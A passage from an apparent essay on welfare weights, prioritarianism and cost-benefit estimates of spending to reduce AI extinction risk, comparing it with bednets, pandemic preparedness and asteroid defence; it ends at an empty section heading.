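Welfare weights can correct this. At an η of 1, each dollar the farmer would pay counts as $50, so her life is also worth $10 million. But higher values of η overshoot:

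| η | Weighted value of the farmer's life | Equivalent number of American lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 1 |
| 1.25 | $27 million | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | $71 million | 7.1 |
| 2 | $500 million | 50 |

According to Anthoff and Tol, the two lives are valued equally when η equals the *income elasticity* of willingness to pay, which is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%. A VSL of 200 times income has an elasticity of 1, so the two values match only if η is also 1. Anthoff and Tol warn that η and the elasticity will be equal only in exceptional cases.

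The elasticity is uncertain. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023) cites studies that put it at roughly 0.5 to 1. At 0.5, the farmer's VSL would be $1.4 million instead of $200,000, and even an η of 1 would make her life count as much as seven American lives.

Economic theory does link the two numbers. The earlier formula for the money value of a year of life, u(c)/u'(c), has an income elasticity of

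η + c/V

where V is that money value. Lashkari puts V at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times yearly consumption, so the second term is about 0.17. With an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, η would have to be between about 0.3 and 0.8. That is well below the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend. The studies of what people pay for safety and the evidence behind the British recommendation don't fit easily into one formula, and an analyst who takes the VSL from one and η from the other will get lives of unequal value.

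The formula also fails at low incomes. The earlier discussion of growth set η at 1 and used the example of a woman who consumes $50,000 a year and whose year of life is worth $150,000. Those numbers imply that a year lived on about $2,500 has no value and that the farmer would be better off dead. Nobody should accept that conclusion, because a function fitted to Americans' choices about small risks does not show whether lives in Malawi are worth living.

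### The case for a single value

The analyst can avoid all these problems by counting lives directly and giving each one the same value. Welfare weights then apply only to money. Applying them to a VSL that is already the same for everyone would be double counting, and would value the farmer's life at $500 million even with η at 1.

Governments already do something close to this within their own borders. Anthoff and Tol note that countries generally value risks to their citizens at the average value for the population, so a poor citizen's death counts as much as a rich one's. They also note that health and safety rules protect foreign visitors as well as citizens. It would be odd to value the farmer's life 98% less once she returns home from visiting a rich country.

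When a donor pays for a poor farmer's bednet, the donor can't judge from the farmer's lack of money how much good it would do her to survive.

The single value can apply to lives or to years of life. If a child would live another 60 years and an adult another 40, counting years gives the child's survival one and a half times the weight of the adult's. Life expectancy is often lower in poor countries, so using local figures to count years would again make a poor child's death count for less because of poverty. One remedy is to use the same expected number of remaining years for people of the same age everywhere.

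When a funder compares lives only with other lives, the money value cancels and η has no effect. But within poverty relief, η greatly affects how saving lives compares with giving cash. If every life is valued at $10 million and η is 1, saving one life is worth as much as giving $200,000 in small amounts to people like the farmer. If bednets cost $4,000 per life saved, they would then do 50 times as much good per dollar as cash. They would do 19 times as much with an η of 1.25, and the same amount with an η of 2.

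The last result should make a funder doubt an η of 2. It implies that people living on $1,000 a year would trade safety for money at $4,000 a life, or four years' consumption. Under the 200-times rule, they would demand $200,000, which is 50 times as much.

### When local values are right

Using a country's own VSL makes sense when the people who benefit also pay. Suppose a poor country considers a road safety rule that would cost each of its one million drivers $20 and save ten lives. Each driver's risk of death would fall by one in 100,000, which is worth $2 to each driver at a VSL of $200,000. An official who used the American VSL would value it at $100 per driver and approve the rule. Drivers would then have to pay ten times what the extra safety is worth to them, with money they might need for food or school fees.

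The same reasoning can guide a donor who has already decided whom to help. Villagers with a VSL of $200,000 would rather have the money than a hospital programme that costs $500,000 for each life it saves, but they would choose bednets that save a life for $4,000 over the money. The villagers' VSL helps the donor choose what to do for them, but it isn't a reason to help Americans instead.

VSLs are also a poor guide to how much risk outsiders may impose. A company that had to pay only the victims' own VSL could pay 98% less by moving a dangerous activity from the United States to the farmer's country. VSLs are based on small risks that people accept in return for something, but the farmer may not have agreed to the company's risk.

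Anthoff and Tol describe five positions that a government could take on the harm its emissions do abroad. It could ignore the harm, or count it only as far as its own citizens care about foreigners. It could value foreign losses like domestic ones. It could act as a good neighbour and count the wellbeing it destroys, which leads to equity weights. Or it could compensate the victims at their own local values. Compensation would be impossible after an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so a government that allows its companies to develop dangerous AI would have to count the risk to foreigners beforehand.

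### What a national VSL shows about AI safety

Suppose a programme would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a million. About 340 million people live in the United States, so the programme would save 340 American lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 billion. If the programme costs less than that, it passes an ordinary American cost-benefit test, even if the test leaves out foreigners and later generations. Jones uses the same kind of reasoning to estimate how much the United States should spend.

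The programme would save about 8,000 lives worldwide in expectation. At $4,000 a life, bednets could save as many for $32 million. As long as nets remain available at that price, a funder who counts only people now alive and values their lives equally should pay no more than $32 million for the programme, less than a hundredth of the limit under the American test.

The national figure is also too narrow, since it leaves out about 96% of the people the programme would protect. Adding the rest of the world at income-scaled values would only partly fix this, because the deaths of all 20 million people in a very poor country would count no more than the deaths of 400,000 Americans.

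Welfare weights still matter for AI disasters that cost people money without killing them. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on payment systems cost average Americans $1 billion and people as poor as the farmer $50 million. Before weighting, the American loss would be 20 times as large. With η at 1, the poor people's loss would count as $2.5 billion.

A national VSL is appropriate if a government would otherwise spend the money on its own citizens and believes it may put them first. Safety work that passes a test based on that VSL is then a better use of money than many roads or tax cuts. If the money would come from the government's aid budget, the comparison should include the lives that the aid would have saved, and safety work that passes the national test may still do less good than the aid.

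## Giving extra weight to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to the city, the second child can get special treatment. If it moves to the suburbs, the first child will flourish, gaining more than the second would have gained in the city. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) gives the two children wellbeing levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. Total wellbeing is higher in the suburbs, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child. Income weights can't justify his view, because they only convert money into wellbeing, and these numbers already measure wellbeing. A parent who chooses the city for Nagel's reason thinks a gain matters more when it goes to a worse-off child.

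### How priority differs from two related ideas

A utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing, already favours giving an extra dollar to a poor farmer over an American, because it does more for the farmer. Priority favours the farmer further, because it counts the same benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. In Parfit's phrase, "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". He pointed out that diminishing marginal utility is a generalisation about what money does for people, with exceptions, since a richer person sometimes gets more out of extra resources. Priority has no such exceptions because it is a moral claim about how much a benefit matters once its size is known.

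Priority also differs from a belief in equality. An egalitarian objects to the gap between people, while a prioritarian cares how badly off each person is, whether or not anybody else is doing better. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about disasters that hurt only the rich. Suppose an AI-assisted attack wipes out the savings of wealthy people and helps nobody. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself have to count the narrower gap as one good thing about the attack, while prioritarians see nothing good in it. Some egalitarians reply that they would still call the attack bad overall, but Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome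 better.

### The formula

A prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(u_N)

where u is each person's wellbeing over a whole life and g is a function that always rises but gets flatter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains what singles out this sum among rankings that depend only on how much wellbeing people have. It is the only kind that meets three conditions. Moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows, is an improvement. People whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. And very small changes in wellbeing never overturn a clear verdict.

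The last condition rules out absolute priority for the worst off. Under absolute priority, a doctor would have to stop one patient's headaches from getting slightly worse before curing a serious illness in thousands of people who were only a little better off.

Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, use the function

g(u) = u^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

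or g(u) = ln u when γ is 1. A small gain to someone at level u then gets a priority weight of 1/u^γ. If γ is 0, every gain counts equally and the view becomes utilitarian. If γ is 1, someone with half as much wellbeing gets twice the weight, and if γ is 2, four times. Taken literally, Parfit's numbers favour the city only if γ is above about 1.9, so someone who agrees with Nagel about the children may hold a stronger view than they realise.

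To apply the formula to money, let η be 1 and let a year's wellbeing be u = ln(c/500), where c is yearly consumption in dollars. An American who consumes $56,000 has a u of 4.72, and a farmer who consumes $1,100 has a u of 0.79. Giving the next dollar to the farmer instead of the American multiplies its weight by

(56,000/1,100) × (4.72/0.79)^γ

The income weight on the left is 51. The priority weight on the right is 1 if γ is 0, about 6 if γ is 1, and about 36 if γ is 2. Multiplying the two weights gives a total of 51, about 305 or about 1,820.

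### The zero point

The $500 in the formula is the consumption at which wellbeing counts as zero. A prioritarian needs this zero point because the weights depend on ratios between people's wellbeing. The farmer has a sixth of the American's wellbeing if zero is set at $500, but nearly two-thirds if it is set at $1. A utilitarian doesn't need a zero point, because adding the same amount to everyone's wellbeing never changes which option has the higher total.

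| Zero point | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 51 | 79 | 124 |
| $100 | 51 | 134 | 355 |
| $500 | 51 | 305 | 1,820 |
| $1,000 | 51 | 2,150 | 90,800 |

As a person's consumption approaches the zero point, her weight grows without limit, and below that point the formula gives no answer. Adler and colleagues treat the zero point as an ethical choice. They set it at $500 a year because that is close to the World Bank's lines for extreme poverty, which were $1.25 and later $1.90 a day. Even at that level, the formula gives no answer for a family living on $450 a year per person. Adler and colleagues could test zero points up to $2,191 only because their model uses average consumption for whole regions, which hides the poorest people.

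They suggest choosing γ by considering how much of the wellbeing a better-off person gives up could be lost before a transfer to someone worse off stopped being worthwhile. If the first person has twice the wellbeing of the second, the limit is 50% if γ is 1, 75% if γ is 2 and 88% if γ is 3. The farmer and the American are further apart, so their limits are 83% if γ is 1 and 97% if γ is 2. In money, taking $100 from the American would be an improvement if at least 33 cents reached the farmer at a γ of 1, or about 5 cents at a γ of 2. With no priority to the worse off, about $2 would have to reach the farmer. Few people would defend the 5-cent transfer, which is a reason to treat 2 as a high value of γ when the zero point is $500.

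### Priority in a climate model

Adler and colleagues wanted to know whether priority to the worse off could replace the pure time preference that economists usually use. They calculated the social cost of carbon in the RICE climate model using two methods. The standard method summed discounted wellbeing, with δ from 0 to 3% and a central value of 1%. The other used the prioritarian sum without δ, with γ from 0 to 3 and a central value of 1. Both used η from 0 to 3.

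The dollar figure per tonne of carbon dioxide depends on who pays for the emissions cuts, because a dollar matters more to a poor region. When Americans pay and the other parameters have their central values, the prioritarian figure is between $2,000 and $5,100, depending on η, while the discounted utilitarian figure is between $300 and $2,000. Both are much lower when Africans pay, or when every region pays in proportion to its consumption.

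Dropping δ raises the social cost of carbon, while adding priority tends to lower it if the people who pay are worse off than the people who benefit. In RICE the first effect is usually larger, except when Africans pay and η is low. When η was at least 0.5, the prioritarian figure was higher than the figure with δ and no priority, whoever paid, though the gap narrowed as η rose. Raising γ always lowers the figure when Africans pay, because Africa today is poorer than every region in the model's future. When Americans pay, raising γ can raise or lower it, because some of the future victims are poorer than Americans today.

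The study is also relevant to Arrow's argument that a δ of zero would require too much sacrifice from people now. With δ, η and γ all at zero, the social cost of carbon reached extreme levels. Raising γ to just 0.3 prevented this, because further sacrifices would have made the present generation too badly off. A funder worried about that burden can therefore limit it by raising γ, without giving anyone less weight for being born later.

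One of their side calculations resembles the choice between AI safety and poverty relief. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $500, and is worth $3,000 to the world if Americans pay but only $100 if Africans pay. An American government would do more good by cutting the tonne than by doing nothing, but it would do even more by sending the $500 to Africa, assuming all the money arrived.

RICE assumes that every region keeps growing, and the study leaves out inequality within regions and uncertainty about damage. It also holds the number of people fixed, so it can't be used to value a policy that prevents extinction.

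### Richer generations and children who die young

The growth term discounts later money but not later lives. Priority can reduce the weight of any later benefit, including health, if the people who get it are better off, but the reduction is modest. After a century of 2% growth, the American's successor would consume about seven times as much, and her yearly wellbeing would rise from 4.72 to 6.70. A given gain in her wellbeing would count for 30% less than the same gain to the American today if γ is 1, and half as much if γ is 2. If an AI boom made people 20 times as rich, the gain would count for 39% less with a γ of 1. These reductions are too small for a funder to dismiss the future, as a δ of 3% would allow.

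Priority makes a larger difference among people alive now, but its effect depends on what counts as being badly off. Parfit considered a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The rich patients are worse off while they are in pain, but the poor are worse off over their whole lives. Nagel and many others judge by whole lives. Parfit set the question aside by assuming that the people in his examples who are worse off at the time are also worse off over their lives.

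Judged over a whole life, a child who dies poor at three is among the worst-off people. In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) use this to support the public health idea that people who have not yet had a reasonable span of life should come first. They also ran a simulation with American survival rates and incomes. With moderate priority to the worse off, saving the young came first and income made no difference, which matches what most people say about policies that save lives.

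An example shows how income cancels out. Suppose lifetime wellbeing is the sum of wellbeing in each year. The farmer's three-year-old daughter has had 2.4 units so far and would have 50 if she lived to 63. The American is 40 and has had 189 units, which would rise to 377 if she lived to 80. The table shows how much saving the child counts relative to saving the American.

| γ | Saving the child relative to saving the American |
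|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 152 |

With no priority, saving the child counts for a quarter as much as saving the American, mainly because the formula assigns little wellbeing to years lived in poverty. If γ is 1, the value of saving her is ln 50 − ln 2.4, or about ln(63/3). Her yearly wellbeing cancels, leaving only her age and life expectancy. The value of saving the American is likewise ln(80/40). Higher values of γ quickly become hard to believe. If γ is 1 or more, saving a baby who would otherwise die at birth has infinite value, because she would have had no wellbeing at all. The value is finite if γ is below 1.

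Lifetime priority favours bednets, which mostly save young children in poor countries. But an AI catastrophe would kill such children too. If a tenth of the world's people were like the farmer's daughter and everyone else were like the American, the average victim would have a weight of 1.34 when γ is 1. Lifetime priority therefore favours nets only to the extent that the children they save are worse off than this average victim.

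### People who may never exist

The formula fails when a choice affects how many people will live. If γ is 2, g(u) is −1/u, which is negative for everyone, so each extra happy person would make the world worse. Parfit's answer was to use other principles instead of prioritarianism in such cases. Another solution is to choose a *critical level*, l, and let each person contribute g(u) − g(l). A new life then improves the world only if its wellbeing is above l.

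Suppose l is 10 units, which is about 13 years of life at the farmer's level, and the American's richer successor lives to 80 and has 536 units. If γ is 0, adding her to the world is worth 11 times as much as saving the farmer's daughter. If γ is 1, it is worth 1.3 times as much, and if γ is 2, about a quarter as much. Raising γ from 0 to 2 therefore reduces the relative value of adding her by a factor of 46. If l is 50 units and γ is 2, adding 22 people like her is worth as much as saving the daughter.

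These are large adjustments, but they don't depend on how many such people there will be. If humanity's survival would allow 100 billion of them to live, cutting extinction risk by one in a million adds 100,000 lives in expectation. With l at 10 and γ at 2, that is worth as much as saving about 24,000 children like the farmer's daughter. If survival would allow ten trillion future lives, the same cut is worth as much as saving about 2.4 million such children. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that on any additive view, the value of future people is proportional to their number. Prioritarianism is additive, so it can still favour preventing extinction over almost anything else. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that their case still holds if the worse off get priority.

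Rejecting additive views may not let a funder avoid this conclusion. If only these people counted, an average utilitarian would rather raise ten billion people from a wellbeing of 1 to 2 than add a trillion people at 1.5, because the average would be higher. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the average has to include everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people and, on their view, animals. If there are ten trillion such creatures with an average wellbeing of zero, improving the lives of the ten billion raises the overall average from 0.001 to 0.002, while adding the trillion raises it to about 0.14.

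Many egalitarian views change in the same way. When the background population is large enough, adding one person barely alters the overall pattern of inequality, so her contribution depends almost entirely on her own wellbeing. Tarsney and Thomas prove that several such views come to agree with prioritarianism as the background grows. Other egalitarian views do not, including one that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives steeply less weight to those higher up. Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background is much larger than the present human population, but much less sure that it exceeds the population of a long future. The result is also weaker for someone who leaves animals out of the background, since only about 100 billion humans have ever lived.

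None of this guarantees that survival is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that under prioritarianism a life of misery detracts more from the world than an equally intense happy life adds. A prioritarian funder who expects a future with a lot of suffering therefore has more reason than a utilitarian with the same expectation to doubt that survival is good.

Prioritarians also face a problem whether or not they set a critical level. Without one, a huge population with lives barely worth living can rank above ten billion excellent lives. This can happen even if the huge population has less total wellbeing, because prioritarians give more weight to wellbeing at low levels. A positive critical level prevents this, but it also means that adding people whose lives are good but below that level makes the world worse.

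### Prospects or outcomes

A safety grant makes everyone slightly less likely to die, and nobody will know whom it saved. Prioritarians disagree about how to value this. *Ex post* prioritarians apply g to each person's wellbeing in each possible outcome, then take the expected value of the total. *Ex ante* prioritarians apply g to each person's expected wellbeing.

Suppose a million children like the farmer's daughter each have a 10% chance of dying soon in an AI catastrophe, and a programme cuts each child's chance by one in a million. It saves one child in expectation. If γ is 1, an ex post prioritarian values the programme at 3.0, the same as rescuing one such child from certain death. An ex ante prioritarian values it at only 1.05, because each child's expected wellbeing is about 45 units, far above the 2.4 of a child who dies at three. If γ is 2, the ex ante value is about a seventeenth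 of the ex post value. For Americans aged 40, who have already had half their lives, the ex ante value is only about a quarter lower than the ex post value when γ is 1.

Bednets lose value in the same way, because nobody knows beforehand which child would have caught malaria. Saving the farmer's daughter counted 4.4 times as much as saving the American ex post, but the ratio falls to about 1.8 ex ante if the child has a 1% risk of dying of malaria and the American has a 10% risk of dying from AI. A clinic that treats children who are already dying keeps its full value under both methods.

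The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a two-person example to show what each method gets wrong. The choice is between a coin toss that gives one person 80 units of wellbeing and the other 20, and a certain 50 for each. An ex ante prioritarian is indifferent, since each person expects 50 either way, even though she knows she will prefer the equal outcome however the coin lands. An ex post prioritarian chooses equality, but favors it too strongly. If γ is 1, she would prefer giving both people 41 for certain to tossing the coin, although each of them expects 50 from the toss.

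Every view that favours narrowing gaps in wellbeing faces some conflict of this kind. One reply is that a gamble with higher expected wellbeing isn't always better for the person who takes it, because losses may matter more to her than equal gains. If her attitude to risk happens to match g, the ex post method never goes against what is better for everyone.

Another method takes each possible outcome and finds the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as that outcome. It then takes the expected value of that level. If everyone were equally well off and would live or die together, this method would value a cut in AI risk just as a utilitarian does. Its drawback is that the wellbeing of people nobody can affect, such as the ancient Egyptians, can change which option is better.

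The ex post method seems the better default for a funder comparing bed nets with AI safety work, because a child who dies of malaria is just as badly off whether or not anyone could have identified her in advance.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher John Broome doubts that prioritarianism is a separate view. Anyone can define a new measure of wellbeing that equals g(u), and a utilitarian who uses it will rank everything as the prioritarian does. Prioritarians answer that a measure of wellbeing has to be plausible in its own right, not adjusted to fit a moral conclusion. I think that reply works in principle, but the practical problem remains.

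A utilitarian who set η at 1.46 would give the farmer's dollar a weight of 305, the same as a prioritarian who set both η and γ at 1. So a funder who has already chosen a high η out of concern about inequality should not add a priority weight for the same reason.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that giving priority to the worse off leads to bad choices when only one person is affected. Suppose Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and has to choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would leave her with a wellbeing of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave her with 2 or 10, respectively. The second has the higher average wellbeing, 6 against 5.5, so it seems the better choice for her. But an ex post prioritarian who uses square roots for g prefers the first, because its average value of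 g is higher, 2.32 against 2.29.

Some prioritarians reply that their principle only settles conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply to Anandi. The philosopher Thomas Porter denies that priority clearly gives the wrong answer in cases like Anandi's. The first reply creates a problem for an ex post prioritarian who values AI safety, because a catastrophe that threatens everyone together also involves little conflict between people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve raise a related objection about competing individual claims, which matters more when a budget has to be divided.

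Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, thinks that comparisons between people matter in themselves. He imagines space travellers who can send a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants need it. He thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to do this if the inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even when the benefit is the same. A prioritarian can agree that it is regrettable in the second case that the asteroid can't go to people who need it more, but that doesn't make the benefit itself any smaller.

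Others think that priority should stop once people have enough. Roger Crisp sets the threshold at the point where we stop feeling compassion for people, since nobody feels sorry for the rich for having less than the super-rich. If everyone in 2126 is above the threshold, their gains would count equally among themselves, but any gain to someone below it today, however small, would come first. Prioritarians reply that if half of humanity would live for 300 years and the other half for 100, it seems better to share a life-extending drug so that everyone lives for 200, even though everyone would have a long life either way.

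The remaining objection is that nobody knows what γ should be. Parfit accepted that the view doesn't settle how much priority to give, which is left to judgement. The same is true of any view that weighs the size of a benefit against who gets it, but here the judgement can change a weight from 51 to 1,820. A funder can start with γ at 0 and 1, try more than one zero point, and report that a decision depends on priority if it changes across these settings.

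## Estimating what AI safety is worth to people alive today

The value of a safety grant depends on δ, η and γ, and also on how much the money lowers the risk and what people would give up for that reduction. The economist Charles Jones combines the last two in an estimate for the United States that takes the development of AI as given and counts only people now alive.

Jones begins with Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit it. Nobody knows whether that was the right amount, but it shows that a rich country will pay a lot to avoid deaths. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of income a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is the most that would be worth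 spending. The right amount depends on how much of the risk spending can remove.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, an average person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If that doesn't happen, people get V, the wellbeing of the rest of their lives, multiplied by a discount factor β because it comes later. The best x maximises

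u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

One more dollar for safety costs u'(c) in wellbeing now. It lowers the probability of extinction by −p'(x), which is worth −p'(x) × βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the benefit of the last dollar are equal:

u'(c) = −p'(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by c × u'(c) and rearranging gives

x/c = [−p'(x) × x/p(x)] × p(x) × [βV/(u'(c) × c)]

The left side is safety spending as a fraction of consumption. The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life.

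Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the size of the risk, the estimate uses 1% over the next two decades. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

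Jones concludes that the best amount to spend on AI safety could be at least 1.8% of GDP, or about $560 billion for the United States.

### The calibrated results

Effectiveness probably changes as spending rises, so the full model uses a formula for the risk:

p(x) = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × exp(−kx)]

Here p₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and k sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, p₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger comes in ten years, η is 2, and the yearly discount factor is 0.99.

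| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% |

The last row adds a future population as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This assumption is very modest by longtermist standards, but it nearly doubles the baseline result.

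Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2% and the share of that risk that spending could remove, between 0 and 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 12.8%.

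The abstract of the published book chapter *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In January 2026, Gilson reported the same simulation results, with average spending of slightly more than 8% of GDP and no spending in about a third of cases.

### Counting ten years of costs

The calibrated percentages are too high because the model leaves out most of the cost. At the baseline, Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay nearly four times what the reduction is worth to them.

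The calculation makes safety look ten times as valuable relative to its cost because it mixes up years and model periods. Each period lasts ten years, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 periods of consumption, but the calculation uses a value based on 180.

If the model counts all ten years of costs and nothing else changes, the best spending at the baseline is zero. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. Spending it would lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at a value of $10 million per statistical life. The best spending would also be zero in most of the simulations.

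The best amount to spend is large again if the risk is higher or if we give some weight to future people. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. At a risk of 1% with the same modest concern for future people, the best amount is about 5% of GDP a year.

The simpler estimate of 1.8% needs a similar correction. It is a fraction of one year's consumption, so spread over ten years it is about 0.18% a year. For the United States that is still roughly $56 billion a year, about 30 times the worldwide total for 2026 in Manifund's list of safety grants.

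In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that would be $1 trillion. With 340 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, it would pay for itself if it lowered a 1% risk to 0.97%. The $1.85 billion on Manifund's list would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in two million. That smaller reduction is much easier to believe, so the case for spending billions is far stronger than the case for spending several percent of GDP.

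### The discount rate matters less than effectiveness

Jones gives an approximate test for when it is best to spend nothing. Take the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, multiply it by the number of years of spending, and multiply again by the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best spending is zero. At the baseline it is

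0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

If the value of life at the time of the danger stayed fixed and only the discounting over the ten years changed, the yearly discount factor would have to fall from 0.99 to less than about 0.89 to bring the result below 1. That means discounting by more than 11% a year, a rate hardly anybody defends for other people's lives. But the result would also fall below 1 if the spending were a third as effective.

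Counting all ten years of costs removes the 10 from the test and lowers the result to 0.3. Even with no discounting, it would stay well below 1. So the discount rate doesn't change the baseline answer either way. Raising δ from zero to 3% reduces the value of a life saved in ten years by about a quarter, while reasonable guesses about effectiveness can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The cost-benefit case for a package of measures

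In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a specific package of measures instead of looking for an ideal share of GDP to spend. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, through vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Smaller amounts would go to reducing the risk of nuclear war and to AI safety.

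They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

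Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is straightforward:

1. At least five-ninths of people would die in a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
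3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit exceeds the cost even on these assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. If the VSL were also $11.8 million and the discount rate 3%, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost.

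The estimate is more cautious than it needs to be because it discounts a fixed value of a statistical life (VSL) at the full rate. But lowering the discount rate from 7% to 3% raises the benefit by less than half, while increasing the assumed reduction in risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies it by five.

The 0.1 points rest on a thought experiment about many worlds that match everything we know about our own. The package is judged to prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about the package's effectiveness, not evidence for it.

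The evidence is better for pandemics. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Spending $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8%. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and AI spending accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. On the most cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 15 in a million. But the estimate of 0.1 percentage points covers the whole package, so it doesn't show whether the AI spending alone would achieve this.

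### Asteroids and the price of reducing risk

Governments have already paid to reduce one extinction risk, that of an asteroid impact. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, uses American spending on asteroid defence to check how much the country will pay in practice. In 2022, NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

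Chevalier estimates that without any defence, there would be about a 2.4 in a million chance each year of an asteroid devastating the United States. Her rough guess is that NASA's work has halved this chance, which over ten years lowers the risk by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. The work cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, or around $0.75 million per life. The benchmark from Jones's model is $7.5 million, the value of an average American's remaining life in ten years' time.

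The $0.75 million figure assumes that another $3 billion would have achieved as much as the first. The government may have stopped there because the next mission would do less, so the figure doesn't show that Americans value their lives at only $0.75 million. Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk, but argues that governments spend far less on such risks than the usual VSL would justify, even when the public supports the work. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do this work.

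The cost of asteroid defence is also a useful comparison for the assumptions about AI. The table shows what it would cost to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. The last row uses the effectiveness of 0.01 and the $1.85 billion of safety grants expected this year. At that effectiveness, doubling the grants would lower a 1% risk by about 69 in a million.

| Assumption | Cost of a one-in-a-million reduction |
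|---|---|
| Jones, calibrated baseline, first dollars spent | $9 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, package cuts risk by 0.1 points | $400 million |
| Chevalier, asteroid defence | $250 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, package cuts risk by 0.5 points | $80 million |
| Jones, effectiveness of 0.01, at current grants | $27 million |

The highest and lowest figures both come from Jones's paper and differ by a factor of more than 300. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth about $3.4 billion to Americans, so safety work fails a national cost-benefit test using the figure in the top row and easily passes using the one in the bottom row. Nobody has yet found a way to measure how much a research grant lowers the risk from AI, whereas an asteroid's path can be measured before and after a collision.

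### Who would pay

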